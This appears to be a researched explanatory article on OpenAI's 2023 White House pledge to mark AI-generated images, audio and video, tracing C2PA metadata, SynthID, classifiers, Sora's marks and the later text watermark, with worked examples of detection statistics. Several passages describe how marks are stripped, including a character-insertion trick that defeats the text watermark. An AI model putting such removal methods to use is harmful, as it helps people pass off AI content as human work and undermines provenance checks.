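# OpenAI's White House pledge on provenance and watermarking, and how far it was kept

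## What OpenAI promised in July 2023, and the ways to mark AI content

In July 2023 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, promised the White House that it would develop ways for people to tell when its systems had made a picture, video or sound recording. The promise centred on provenance, which is information about where content came from and how someone made or edited it, and watermarks, which are signals in the content itself, such as in its pixels or sound. Both were meant to address concerns about fraud and political fakery, with a US presidential election due in 2024. OpenAI has since put such signals into images, video and audio. The 2023 promise did not cover text, but in October 2026 OpenAI extended the work to text in the European Union, where the law requires it.

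At a short event on 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended for the company, according to *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (Smith, 2023), written for the White House press corps. The commitments ranged from safety testing and cybersecurity to research on social harms, and the fifth was the pledge on provenance and watermarking. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but he also said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws and oversight.

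The commitments relied mostly on the companies' word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no terms on enforcement or compliance in the announcement. It did see a way to enforce them indirectly, through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair and deceptive business practices and has in the past treated a company's broken public promise as one. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Tech Companies Agree to Develop Mechanisms for Identifying AI-Generated Works* (2024), reports critics' complaint that the commitments were vague and had no measures of success, which took the pressure off companies to solve the hard technical problems. The comment treats the fifth commitment as more specific than the rest because it names a mechanism, which is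 fair, although the specifics come with many conditions.

### What the wording required

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. OpenAI reprinted the list of commitments word for word on its website, so it is clear which version the company accepted.

In the pledge, the companies agreed to develop robust provenance or watermarking, or both, for the audio and visual content (still images and video) that their systems generate. They also promised tools or APIs (interfaces that let other software send requests) to determine whether a company's system had created a piece of content. They agreed to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a common technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated media from other media.

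A company can comply by attaching provenance data without using watermarking, since the commitment accepts either technique. The provenance has to be "robust", but the White House set no test for this, such as a list of edits that a mark must survive or a minimum detection rate. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. The commitment also doesn't specify who should have access to the checking tools. A detector open only to a company's own staff would satisfy the sentence about these tools, though it would sit poorly with the commitment's heading, which is about enabling users to understand what they are looking at.

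The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful" than any on the market in July 2023. For images, the White House named OpenAI's DALL·E 2 as the benchmark, so a weaker image model would not be covered however many people used it. The document gives no benchmark for audio or video, so it is hard to tell which voice or video generators it covers.

A second condition, on timing, may matter more. The duty to mark content applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and the pledge sets no deadline for developing one. A company can therefore postpone this duty by working slowly, although it would break the promise to develop a system if it never tried. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit in October 2023, OpenAI (2023) described DALL·E 3 as within the scope of its commitments and as its first major new model since signing them. OpenAI also described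 its approach to provenance as still under development, with deployment across "new frontier systems" to follow. Read literally, the pledge treats DALL·E 3 as powerful enough to be covered but released too early for OpenAI to have to mark its images.

The pledge also exempts content that is "readily distinguishable from reality" and content that a company designs to be recognisable as its AI's work. The text gives the default voices of AI assistants as an example, but the exemption may be broader than that suggests. On a plain reading, a cartoon or a painting of a dragon wouldn't need a mark either.

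The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The White House did not specify whose regulations, so it is unclear whether a European law could end the commitments.

The White House wanted users to be able to tell easily whether a recording or picture was original or made by AI, and Biden spoke of "labeling". But the pledge requires no visible label, and it puts no duty on the social networks and messaging apps where people come across the content. OpenAI could therefore meet every term and still do little to help people recognize a fake.

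Whether the pledge caused anything OpenAI did later is a separate question. The company was already working on watermarks before it signed. In June 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the EU commissioner Thierry Breton and said in a video clip that he "would love to show" OpenAI's work on watermarks "very soon", according to *Tech Titans Promise Watermarks to Expose AI Creations*, an AFP story in SecurityWeek.

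### The confusion over text

Several news reports on the day overstated the scope of the pledge. In the Reuters story *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, Bartz and Hu wrote that the companies would watermark "all forms of content", including text. The German broadcaster DW (2023) also listed text, but it quoted a White House official as saying "the point here is that it applies to audio and visual content". The AFP story in SecurityWeek carries the same quotation.

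The mistake probably began with *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet the White House issued alongside the full text. It summarizes the fifth commitment in one sentence about users knowing "when content is AI generated", without limiting this to any medium. The commitment itself repeats the words "audio or visual" from its heading to its last line, and OpenAI read it the same way in October 2023, when it wrote of identifying "audiovisual content". The commitment therefore doesn't support the accusation that OpenAI broke this promise by holding back a watermark for text, although the fact sheet does.

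### Metadata, watermarks and classifiers

OpenAI's October update sorted the available techniques into metadata, watermarks and classifiers. These fail in different ways, and much of the argument over the pledge is about those failures.

Metadata is information that travels in a file alongside the content, like the date and camera model in a phone photo. Anyone can type a false entry into ordinary metadata, so the better systems sign it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and AI companies, camera makers and news organisations are adopting it. According to C2PA, the software that makes an image also writes a record, called a Content Credential, of what tool made the image and whether AI was involved. The software then computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the image changes, and adds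 it to the record. Finally, it signs the record with a private key, a number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

To verify the image later, someone computes its hash again. If the new hash matches the one in the record, nobody has altered the image since it was signed. If the signature is also valid and the signer is on a list of trusted issuers, the record is genuine. Copying an OpenAI credential onto a news photograph produces a mismatch, as does retouching an OpenAI image and leaving the old credential attached.

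A valid credential from OpenAI is very strong evidence that OpenAI's software issued that record for that exact file, but no evidence that the picture is accurate or its caption truthful. A missing credential is much less informative, because the record is stored alongside the pixels rather than in them. A screenshot, for example, saves what is on the screen to a new file without the credential. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also lists resizing, format changes, and ordinary uploads and downloads as ways a file can lose its record. C2PA itself answers only "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials.

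Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to remove, and the pledge does not specify whether "robust" means resistant to forgery or to removal. C2PA offers a partial remedy when the metadata is lost, because a checker can use a watermark or a digital fingerprint of the image to find a copy of the record in online storage.

A watermark partly avoids the screenshot problem because its information is encoded in the pixels or words themselves, not in a separate field that can be stripped out. NIST, the US standards agency, makes this distinction in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). Some watermarks are visible, like the row of five coloured squares at the bottom of DALL·E images, which anyone can crop out. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove. Srinivasan's *Detecting AI fingerprints* (2024) describes two main designs. In the first, developers train one model to hide a faint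 pattern in an image and a second model to find it, which is how SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, works on images. The second relies on the many small random choices that generative models make as they work. The developer uses a secret key to tilt those choices in a direction that only the holder of the key knows to look for.

A made-up example shows why the second design can be so reliable. Suppose the key splits the options at each step into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the generator picks from the favoured half more often. Content from any other source will match favoured options about half the time, so the detector should count roughly 100 matches in 200 steps. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tries. The developer chooses the count that triggers an alarm, which largely sets the false positive rate, the share of other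 content that the detector wrongly flags. But the method requires the generator to have enough options to choose between. Srinivasan points out that text offers fewer than images and sound, so it is harder to mark.

When a detector finds a watermark, the system that uses that mark very probably produced at least part of the content, but the detection reveals little else. In its developer guide, *Content provenance*, OpenAI warns users not to treat a detection as a complete history of a file, or to infer from it who made the content or what prompt they used. Deliberate attacks are also a worry. Srinivasan cites Duke University researchers who fooled trained-model detectors with pixel changes too small to see.

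A negative result is less conclusive than a positive one. OpenAI's help page lists many reasons why its own content might show no signal. The file may predate the marking or come from a product that does not apply it, compression or cropping may have removed the watermark, or an audio clip may be too short. The content may also come from another company's AI. A developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so ruling out AI in general would mean running every company's detector, and even that would miss content from systems that don't mark their output. In November 2025 companies were still applying such tools inconsistently, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

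A classifier is a model that has learned statistical differences between AI-made and other content, and it estimates from the content alone which kind a file is. Because it needs no mark, it is the only one of the three techniques that can work on old files or on the output of a developer who refuses to cooperate. However, a positive result is an educated guess. Nobody planted the patterns the classifier looks for, so developers can't calculate in advance how often those patterns will appear by chance in a real photograph. They have to measure the false positive rate on test data, and that rate may not hold for content that differs from the test data.

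Srinivasan thinks that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for many practical uses, such as education or spam detection. If 100 of 10,000 images came from an AI system, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 99 genuine images, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. The five AI images it misses will look to the user the same as the images it correctly cleared.

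A classifier could count as one of the tools for checking content promised in the pledge. It could hardly replace provenance or a watermark, because it adds nothing to the file, and the mark described in the pledge is meant to identify the service or model that made the content.

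## Images, audio and video: what OpenAI marked, 2024 to 2026

### DALL·E 3 and signed metadata

OpenAI's first major image model after the pledge, DALL·E 3, launched without signed metadata. The company announced it in September 2023 and released it to paying ChatGPT customers on 19 October, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023). OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* described only one provenance tool, a classifier for internal use. In early tests the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% after common changes such as compression. OpenAI cautioned that the classifier could show only that an image had probably come from DALL·E.

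In mid-January 2024, OpenAI was still planning to add credentials to DALL·E 3 images, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils plans for tackling abuse ahead of 2024 elections* (2024). OpenAI switched them on for ChatGPT's website and the API on 6 February and promised to add them on phones by 12 February, Silicon Republic reported. By 6 February, people had been making DALL·E 3 images for about three and a half months with no signed record of their origin.

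The pledge's condition on timing excuses that gap, and the metadata OpenAI added in February was, strictly, more than the pledge required.

The excuse is weaker when judged by the pledge's purpose, because OpenAI didn't have to invent anything. The C2PA standard already existed, and OpenAI acknowledged that metadata takes few resources to add. The acknowledgement came in a case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups on responsible AI. OpenAI said it had considered metadata but chose to start with a classifier, because even unsophisticated people could remove metadata and few browsers and platforms displayed it. That is a defensible technical judgement, but it left anyone who came across a DALL·E 3 image with nothing to check.

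The pledge may have added pressure to work on image provenance that was already under way. In the case study, OpenAI wrote that it began seriously discussing the subject in early 2023, some months before the White House event. But it also said the pledge underscored the subject's importance, and one of its goals was to match or exceed its industry partners' commitments. The 2024 elections were probably another reason for the work, since OpenAI (2024) announced the credentials as part of its preparations for them.

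The record in a DALL·E 3 file identifies the model. Images from ChatGPT also carry a reference to ChatGPT, which distinguishes them from images made through the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI equips DALL-E 3 with C2PA metadata*. In OpenAI's examples, the record made files between 3% and 32% larger, and the company expected almost no delay in generating images. Anyone could read the record by uploading the file to Content Credentials Verify, a public website.

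When OpenAI later added a tool to ChatGPT for editing DALL·E 3 images, it also had the credential record any edits and how they were made. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives the example of a user adding a Santa hat to a generated image of a caterpillar. That image's updated credential lists the tool, the edit and a change of file format, so a later viewer can see the image's origin and how it was changed.

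All of this depends on the metadata staying with the file. In a passage quoted by Tech Monitor, OpenAI warned at launch that people could easily remove the metadata, by accident or on purpose, and that most social media platforms removed it from uploads. The pledge accepts metadata as a measure, but the warning is hard to reconcile with the pledge's word "robust".

### The image classifier and who could use it

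On 7 May 2024 OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee, which gave it a say in the standard its images already used. This furthered its promise to work with industry peers and standards bodies towards a common framework. The same day OpenAI announced it was joining Microsoft in a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for AI education. The organisations it named were Older Adults Technology Services, part of the American seniors' organisation AARP; International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy; and Partnership on AI. The pledge did not require a fund, but credentials are of little use unless people know about them.

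OpenAI also began taking applications to test its image classifier. This was its most direct step so far toward keeping its promise to provide tools that determine whether its systems made a piece of content. The classifier could work even on an image that had lost its C2PA metadata. OpenAI opened it only to a first group of approved testers, such as research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits. In January it had planned to include platforms too, which are the ones that could check images at scale, but the May announcement didn't name them.

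Anyone can read metadata, but the owner of a classifier has to decide who may run it. According to the case study, OpenAI was cautious about this because it was afraid of promising too much. In July 2023 it had withdrawn a classifier for text, partly over concern that people were relying on it for consequential decisions despite its stated limits. OpenAI concluded that users may overlook such limits and become falsely confident. It thought it prudent to restrict the new, experimental classifier, but accepted that social media companies and academic researchers might need access for it to reduce harm.

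OpenAI also had a less public-minded reason. It judged the classifier mainly by how much the tool helped the company learn about abuse and improve its own safety systems. That use is worthwhile but does little for the users the pledge was meant to help.

OpenAI reported that in internal tests, an early version of its classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that were not AI-made. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation made little difference, but some other changes reduced performance. The classifier more often misidentified images from other AI generators, flagging 5–10% of them as DALL·E 3's.

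How often the tool's flags are correct depends on the mix of images people check. If a newsroom checked 1,000 DALL·E 3 images and 99,000 ordinary photographs, the classifier would correctly flag about 980 of the DALL·E 3 images. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would also flag 495 photographs, so about a third of its 1,475 flags would be false. If 10,000 of the photographs were replaced with images from other AI models, the classifier would wrongly flag between 500 and 1,000 of those, and false flags could outnumber correct ones. But in a batch split evenly between DALL·E 3 images and photographs, at most about one flag in 200 would be false.

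So the classifier could be very useful to a researcher with a folder of suspicious images but quite misleading to someone checking images from a feed. This supports OpenAI's worry about false confidence, but it doesn't explain why platforms, which could have combined the result with other evidence, had to wait.

### Marks on voices and video

In its May 2024 announcement, OpenAI described an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its model for producing custom voices. Only participants in a limited research preview could use the model. The pledge, as reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, covers "publicly available systems", so it arguably didn't require this watermark. Custom voices are an obvious tool for impersonation, so they were a sensible place to start. But OpenAI didn't announce SynthID watermarks for audio from ChatGPT and its API until July 2026. The pledge exempts the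 default voices of AI assistants, which may excuse some of that delay.

OpenAI marked video more heavily. It had promised to add C2PA metadata to Sora, its video generator, when it launched the model broadly, and did so in December 2024. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) lists metadata on all files, an animated visible watermark by default, and an internal search tool that helped OpenAI's investigators determine whether a clip came from Sora. The metadata and watermark address the duty to mark content, and the search tool addresses the duty to develop ways of checking it. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's Sora is here* called the metadata and search tool an important start but noted that only OpenAI could use the search tool.

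Paying users could download Sora videos without the visible watermark. OpenAI allowed this after artists who tested the model said the watermark got in the way of their work. Those files still had provenance metadata, but OpenAI had already warned that most platforms would remove it.

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which generated sound and more realistic video, and an accompanying social app. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) stated that every Sora video included visible and invisible signals and C2PA metadata. But OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published the same day, limited these measures to "first-party" products, meaning OpenAI's own website and app, and left out software that other companies might build on the model.

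The version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). This is the clearest case in which OpenAI seems to have fallen short of the pledge's wording, because it had been using C2PA metadata for well over a year and had no technical reason to leave it out. The White House never set a power threshold for video models, but Sora 2 was far more capable than the video generators of July 2023, so OpenAI would have a weak case that the pledge didn't cover it. The company could also argue that its internal detection tools were a robust mechanism in themselves, but that defence is weak because the pledge envisages a mark that identifies the service or model.

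Even videos downloaded from OpenAI's own site may not always have had metadata. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, describes one user's test of Sora 2 downloads. Videos with the visible watermark, the only kind most users could download, had no C2PA metadata. Only the unwatermarked versions, available to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan, had it. But the Post found the metadata in the clip it generated, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports it in a video saved with Sora's download button in January 2026. OpenAI may have changed its practice between these tests, or treated some downloads differently. If the LessWrong test is right, the claim that all Sora videos had metadata was false at the time. The pledge may still have been satisfied, because the affected videos carried a visible Sora watermark.

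### What happened to Sora's marks on social media

The Post mainly tested what happens after a video leaves OpenAI. Its reporters generated a clip with Sora, confirmed that the credentials named OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a notice that referred to "altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it.

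This was a single clip, but the result was the same on all eight platforms and fits OpenAI's 2024 warning about DALL·E 3. The pledge puts no duty on platforms, so their failure is not a breach by OpenAI, but it made the metadata almost no use to the people the pledge was meant to help. Some of the platforms' owners, including Google and Meta, sat with OpenAI on C2PA's steering committee, so they almost certainly knew about the standard.

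Visible watermarks don't depend on a platform's cooperation in the same way, but the Post reported that services for removing Sora's watermark had appeared online. OpenAI also loosened its own commitment to the watermark. At launch, it wrote that all outputs carried a visible watermark. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said this only of "many outputs".

Larger audits suggest that platforms have improved since, though from a low base. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit in 2026, with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best and labelled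 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. These totals mix several companies' tools, so they don't show how well OpenAI's marks survived. A missing label also doesn't prove that the metadata was gone. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

Viewers had few ways to check a suspicious clip that carried no label. OpenAI kept its Sora detector internal. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots on fake videos in January 2026, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the Sora clips as fake. OpenAI doesn't claim that ChatGPT can recognise such videos, but its answers included that caveat in only 2.5% of the tests.

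In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora to use its staff and scarce computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API. A later report, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, suggests that the closure may not be permanent.

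### SynthID and a public checking tool

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced its largest set of provenance measures so far. It had become a "Conforming Generator Product" under C2PA's rules, which gives platforms a trusted way to read OpenAI's metadata, preserve it and pass it on. This helps fulfil the promise of a common framework, although platforms can still choose not to keep the metadata.

The second measure addressed the loss of metadata on platforms that don't keep it. OpenAI began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, alongside the metadata, to images from ChatGPT, its API and its coding agent Codex. The two together fit the pledge's word "robust" much better than metadata alone.

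Using another company's watermark also helps because each detector recognises only its own mark. Google (2026) named OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs among the new SynthID partners; Nvidia had joined the year before. Google also announced plans to add checks for SynthID and Content Credentials to its search engine and Chrome browser. People could then check a picture where they find it, without first guessing which company's AI made it.

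OpenAI's third measure was a web page where anyone can upload an image and check it for both marks. It was the company's first public verification tool, and it came almost three years after OpenAI promised to develop such tools. The delay didn't break the pledge, which set no deadline and didn't require public access. If the tool finds neither mark, the result is inconclusive, because an OpenAI image can lose both. This time OpenAI addressed the old fear of false confidence by limiting what the tool concludes rather than who may use it.

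OpenAI published less about this tool's accuracy than it had about the 2024 classifier. Its announcement gave no detection rate or false positive rate, and in a June help page it said only that errors were possible but rare. Checking for a watermark should produce far fewer false alarms than using a classifier, and outsiders can now test the tool themselves, but OpenAI could still have published the figures.

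On 31 July OpenAI extended SynthID to "supported" audio from ChatGPT and the API, and the public tool began to accept audio files. OpenAI also opened a verification API, which lets newsrooms and platforms build the check into their own software. The pledge had asked for "tools or APIs", and OpenAI now offered both to the public.

The pledge may have had little to do with the timing of the May launch. Three weeks later, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI backed a new EU code of practice on marking AI content and listed its image measures as evidence of its commitment. An approaching legal duty is a more likely reason than a three-year-old voluntary promise, although OpenAI described the measures as the product of years of research.

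Until May 2026, the public could check an OpenAI image only if its metadata was intact. This is still true of most older images, because images made before OpenAI adopted SynthID lack that watermark. OpenAI's public tool could not check audio until the end of July. Coverage still varies by product, model and file type, according to a help page that OpenAI updated in August.

Video is the largest remaining gap. The August page lists marks for images and audio but none for video, and the public tool doesn't accept video files. OpenAI had closed the Sora app three weeks before it launched the tool, but videos that people had already downloaded and shared remained in circulation. If one of them has lost its metadata and visible watermark, OpenAI may still be able to trace it with its internal search tools, but the public can't.

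## Text: the classifier withdrawn, the watermark held back, and the EU rollout

### The classifier OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI first tried to identify AI writing before it signed the pledge, which did not cover text. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, it released a free classifier that rated how likely a passage was to be AI-written. In OpenAI's own tests, the tool labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written texts "likely AI-written". At those rates, a teacher who ran it on 100 essays, 20 of them by ChatGPT, could expect it to flag about five of those 20 and seven of the 80 written by people. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, the day before the White House event. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, said in 2026 that the reason was the tool's low accuracy.

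Classifiers have improved much since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four of them, and the best, a commercial product called Pangram, produced almost no false positives or false negatives on their texts. It stayed largely accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text disguised with "humanizer" software, where the other three were less consistent. OpenAI's 26% is therefore a poor guide to what classifiers can do now. Watermarks still have an advantage, because their developers can largely calculate the false positive rate in advance.

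### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The kind of watermark AI companies now use leaves the probabilities unchanged on average but changes the source of the randomness.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and readers won't care which. Without a watermark, the software uses an ordinary random number to choose between them. With one, it feeds a secret key and the last few words into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The function gives each candidate word a number, which the software uses to help choose the next word. A detector with the same key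 can recompute the numbers from the text alone and test whether the chosen words have higher numbers than expected by chance.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed an early version of this in 2022. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the formula. Each candidate token has a probability *p* from the model and a number *R* between 0 and 1 from the key. The system writes the token with the largest *R*^(1/*p*).

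Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and the key gives it 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and the key gives it 0.8. The formula yields about 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.57 for "grey", so the model writes "grey". After different preceding words, the key would give different numbers, and the model would often write "overcast" instead. Over many contexts, it would write "overcast" 60% of the time, the same as without the watermark.

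To test a text, the detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − R) and adds up the scores. Unmarked tokens average 1, while the average for watermarked tokens depends on how much choice the model had. If it was choosing between two equally likely words each time, watermarked tokens average 1.5. Over 200 such choices, watermarked text would total about 300, while unmarked text would total about 200 with a standard deviation of 14, so unmarked text is very unlikely to reach 300 by chance. Over only 20 choices, the totals would be about 30 and 20, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and unmarked text could plausibly reach 30 by chance.

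Most words in a real passage offer much less choice than that. When only one token will do, the score averages 1 with or without the watermark, so the token doesn't help detection. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an example of a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words were likely places for a swap. This is why short texts, mathematics and computer code are hard to mark.

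Aaronson's scheme may well be the tool that OpenAI later held back, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. *Improve the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) refers to the scheme as OpenAI's. Press accounts of the unreleased tool describe small changes to how ChatGPT selects tokens, which fits Aaronson's method but also several others.

### The tool OpenAI didn't release

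In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year, so it was finished around the time of the pledge. *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the report's main passages. Staff had been arguing about the project for about two years. According to internal documents the Journal saw, the watermark was 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". One person familiar with the matter told the paper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

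The 99.9% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Justin Fisher, commenting on the Daily Nous post, pointed out that "enough" text might mean several books' worth. Almost any statistical watermark can reach a similar figure if the text is long enough and nobody edits it. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to how often the detector flags ChatGPT's text or how often it correctly leaves other text unflagged.

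The Journal also reported on two surveys from April 2023, quoted in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024). OpenAI commissioned the first, in which people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed believed cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

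OpenAI replied on 4 August 2024 in an update to its May post on provenance. It confirmed that it had developed a text watermark, described it as "highly accurate", and gave several reasons for still weighing whether to use it.

The first was that the watermark was easy to defeat. OpenAI wrote that it survived local changes such as paraphrasing but was less robust when someone translated the text or had another AI model reword it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete those characters from the output. This works because the key's numbers depend on the preceding tokens, so the detector computes the wrong numbers once the characters are gone.

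The weakness is real, but OpenAI was applying a stricter standard to text than to images. By then it had been adding metadata to DALL·E 3 images for six months, knowing that a screenshot would remove it. Many people who pass off AI writing as their own also make no effort to disguise it. One commenter on Daily Nous, who had taught for 15 years, compared a watermark to a speed limit, which determined drivers ignore but still slows traffic. Another, Nate Sharadin, thought a detector was useless if it failed after another model paraphrased the text once. A watermark seems likely to reduce cheating on homework but do little against organised disinformation.

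OpenAI's second worry was that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers. It cited its own research but published no figures. A classifier might mistake a non-native speaker's own prose for a machine's, but a watermark detector has no particular tendency to do so, because the writer doesn't have the key. The risk with a watermark is that a teacher or employer treats a correct detection as proof of cheating. How much this affects someone depends on how they use the tool. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of the AI's words to detect, while a translation by its model Claude carries the watermark throughout. The detector therefore couldn't distinguish a student who drafts an essay in Spanish and has an AI translate it from one who has the AI write it. This is a good reason to control who runs the detector and how they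 interpret its results, but a weaker reason to have no watermark.

OpenAI's third reason was that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives when checking large volumes of text. At a rate of 0.1%, a million essays written by people would yield 1,000 wrong flags. A developer can raise the threshold to reduce that number, but the detector will then miss more AI text. OpenAI was more hopeful about signed metadata, which it said had no false positives, but its research on this was at an early stage. Metadata also suits text poorly, because it stays with the original file when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

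Finally, OpenAI had put audio and visual content first because it was widely thought to be riskier. That matches the pledge and explains the order of the work, but not why OpenAI didn't release a text tool it had already finished.

The reply didn't mention competition, but the Journal reported that employees had wavered between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users. The 30% figure shows why they might worry about losing users. People don't always do what they tell a survey they will, and the question assumed a rival with no watermark, but several such rivals existed in 2023 and 2024. Willison argues that this made a watermark both ineffective and bad for business, because a determined cheat could switch to another company's model.

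Google took the risk and has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024. According to Anthropic, Google had first served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. This suggests that people don't notice the watermark in the writing, although the test can't show how many would leave if they knew a teacher could check for it.

OpenAI's technical objections were mostly sound, but they don't fully explain the delay, because the watermark it released two years later had much the same weaknesses. By then EU law required its competitors to mark their text as well, which removed much of the commercial disadvantage of watermarking in Europe. Commercial worries were probably a substantial part of the reason for the delay, though the public evidence can't show whether they were decisive.

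### textGrain and its terms

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, largely because of EU law rather than its 2023 pledge. In an update that day to its May post on provenance, the company wrote that it was extending the work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* gives the same reason and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

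Over the following weeks, OpenAI planned to start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex by default in the EU, on both free and paid plans. Nothing changes for users of those products elsewhere. API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on for select models, but it is off by default. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI didn't name those models or explain what makes text "eligible". The opt-in could leave a large gap in coverage, because much AI writing reaches people through other companies' products.

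Only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use the detector. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, notes that a newsroom might qualify, but ordinary readers can't check a passage themselves, as they can an image or a sound file. OpenAI cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Li Xiang, first author on the textGrain paper, gave China Science Daily (2026) another reason, which is that an attacker with an open detector could keep rewriting a text and resubmitting it until the watermark no longer showed.

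### The entropy budget

textGrain differs from Aaronson's scheme mainly in how far the key controls the choice of words. In Aaronson's version the key and the preceding words settle the next token completely, so a model given the same prompt twice tends to write the same answer twice. textGrain leaves some of the choice to chance.

Li explained the idea with a sentence about the weather that was equally likely to end in "warm" or "cold". In his simplified example, half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words are still equally likely when averaged over all keys. Any single key makes one word more likely, but the model can still write either.

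Entropy measures how open such a choice is. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all candidate tokens. With logarithms to base 2, an even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits. The key in Li's example therefore removes about 12% of the entropy, while Aaronson's scheme would remove all of it. In textGrain, a budget, β, caps the share of each token's entropy that the key may remove.

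Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe how the system keeps to that budget. The system uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random-looking numbers, one row per block. An optimisation step then shifts probability towards the blocks with high numbers in each column, without changing any block's average probability across the columns or exceeding the budget. The system picks a column, draws a block using the shifted probabilities, and draws a token from that block.

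A small budget keeps the writing varied but gives the detector less evidence. Sander and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable for any watermark that preserves the model's probabilities on average, because the evidence a detector gains from a token can't exceed the entropy the key removed.

### How well it works

OpenAI reported that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics. OpenAI also tested a watermarked version of its Astra model on standard benchmarks and found no meaningful loss of quality.

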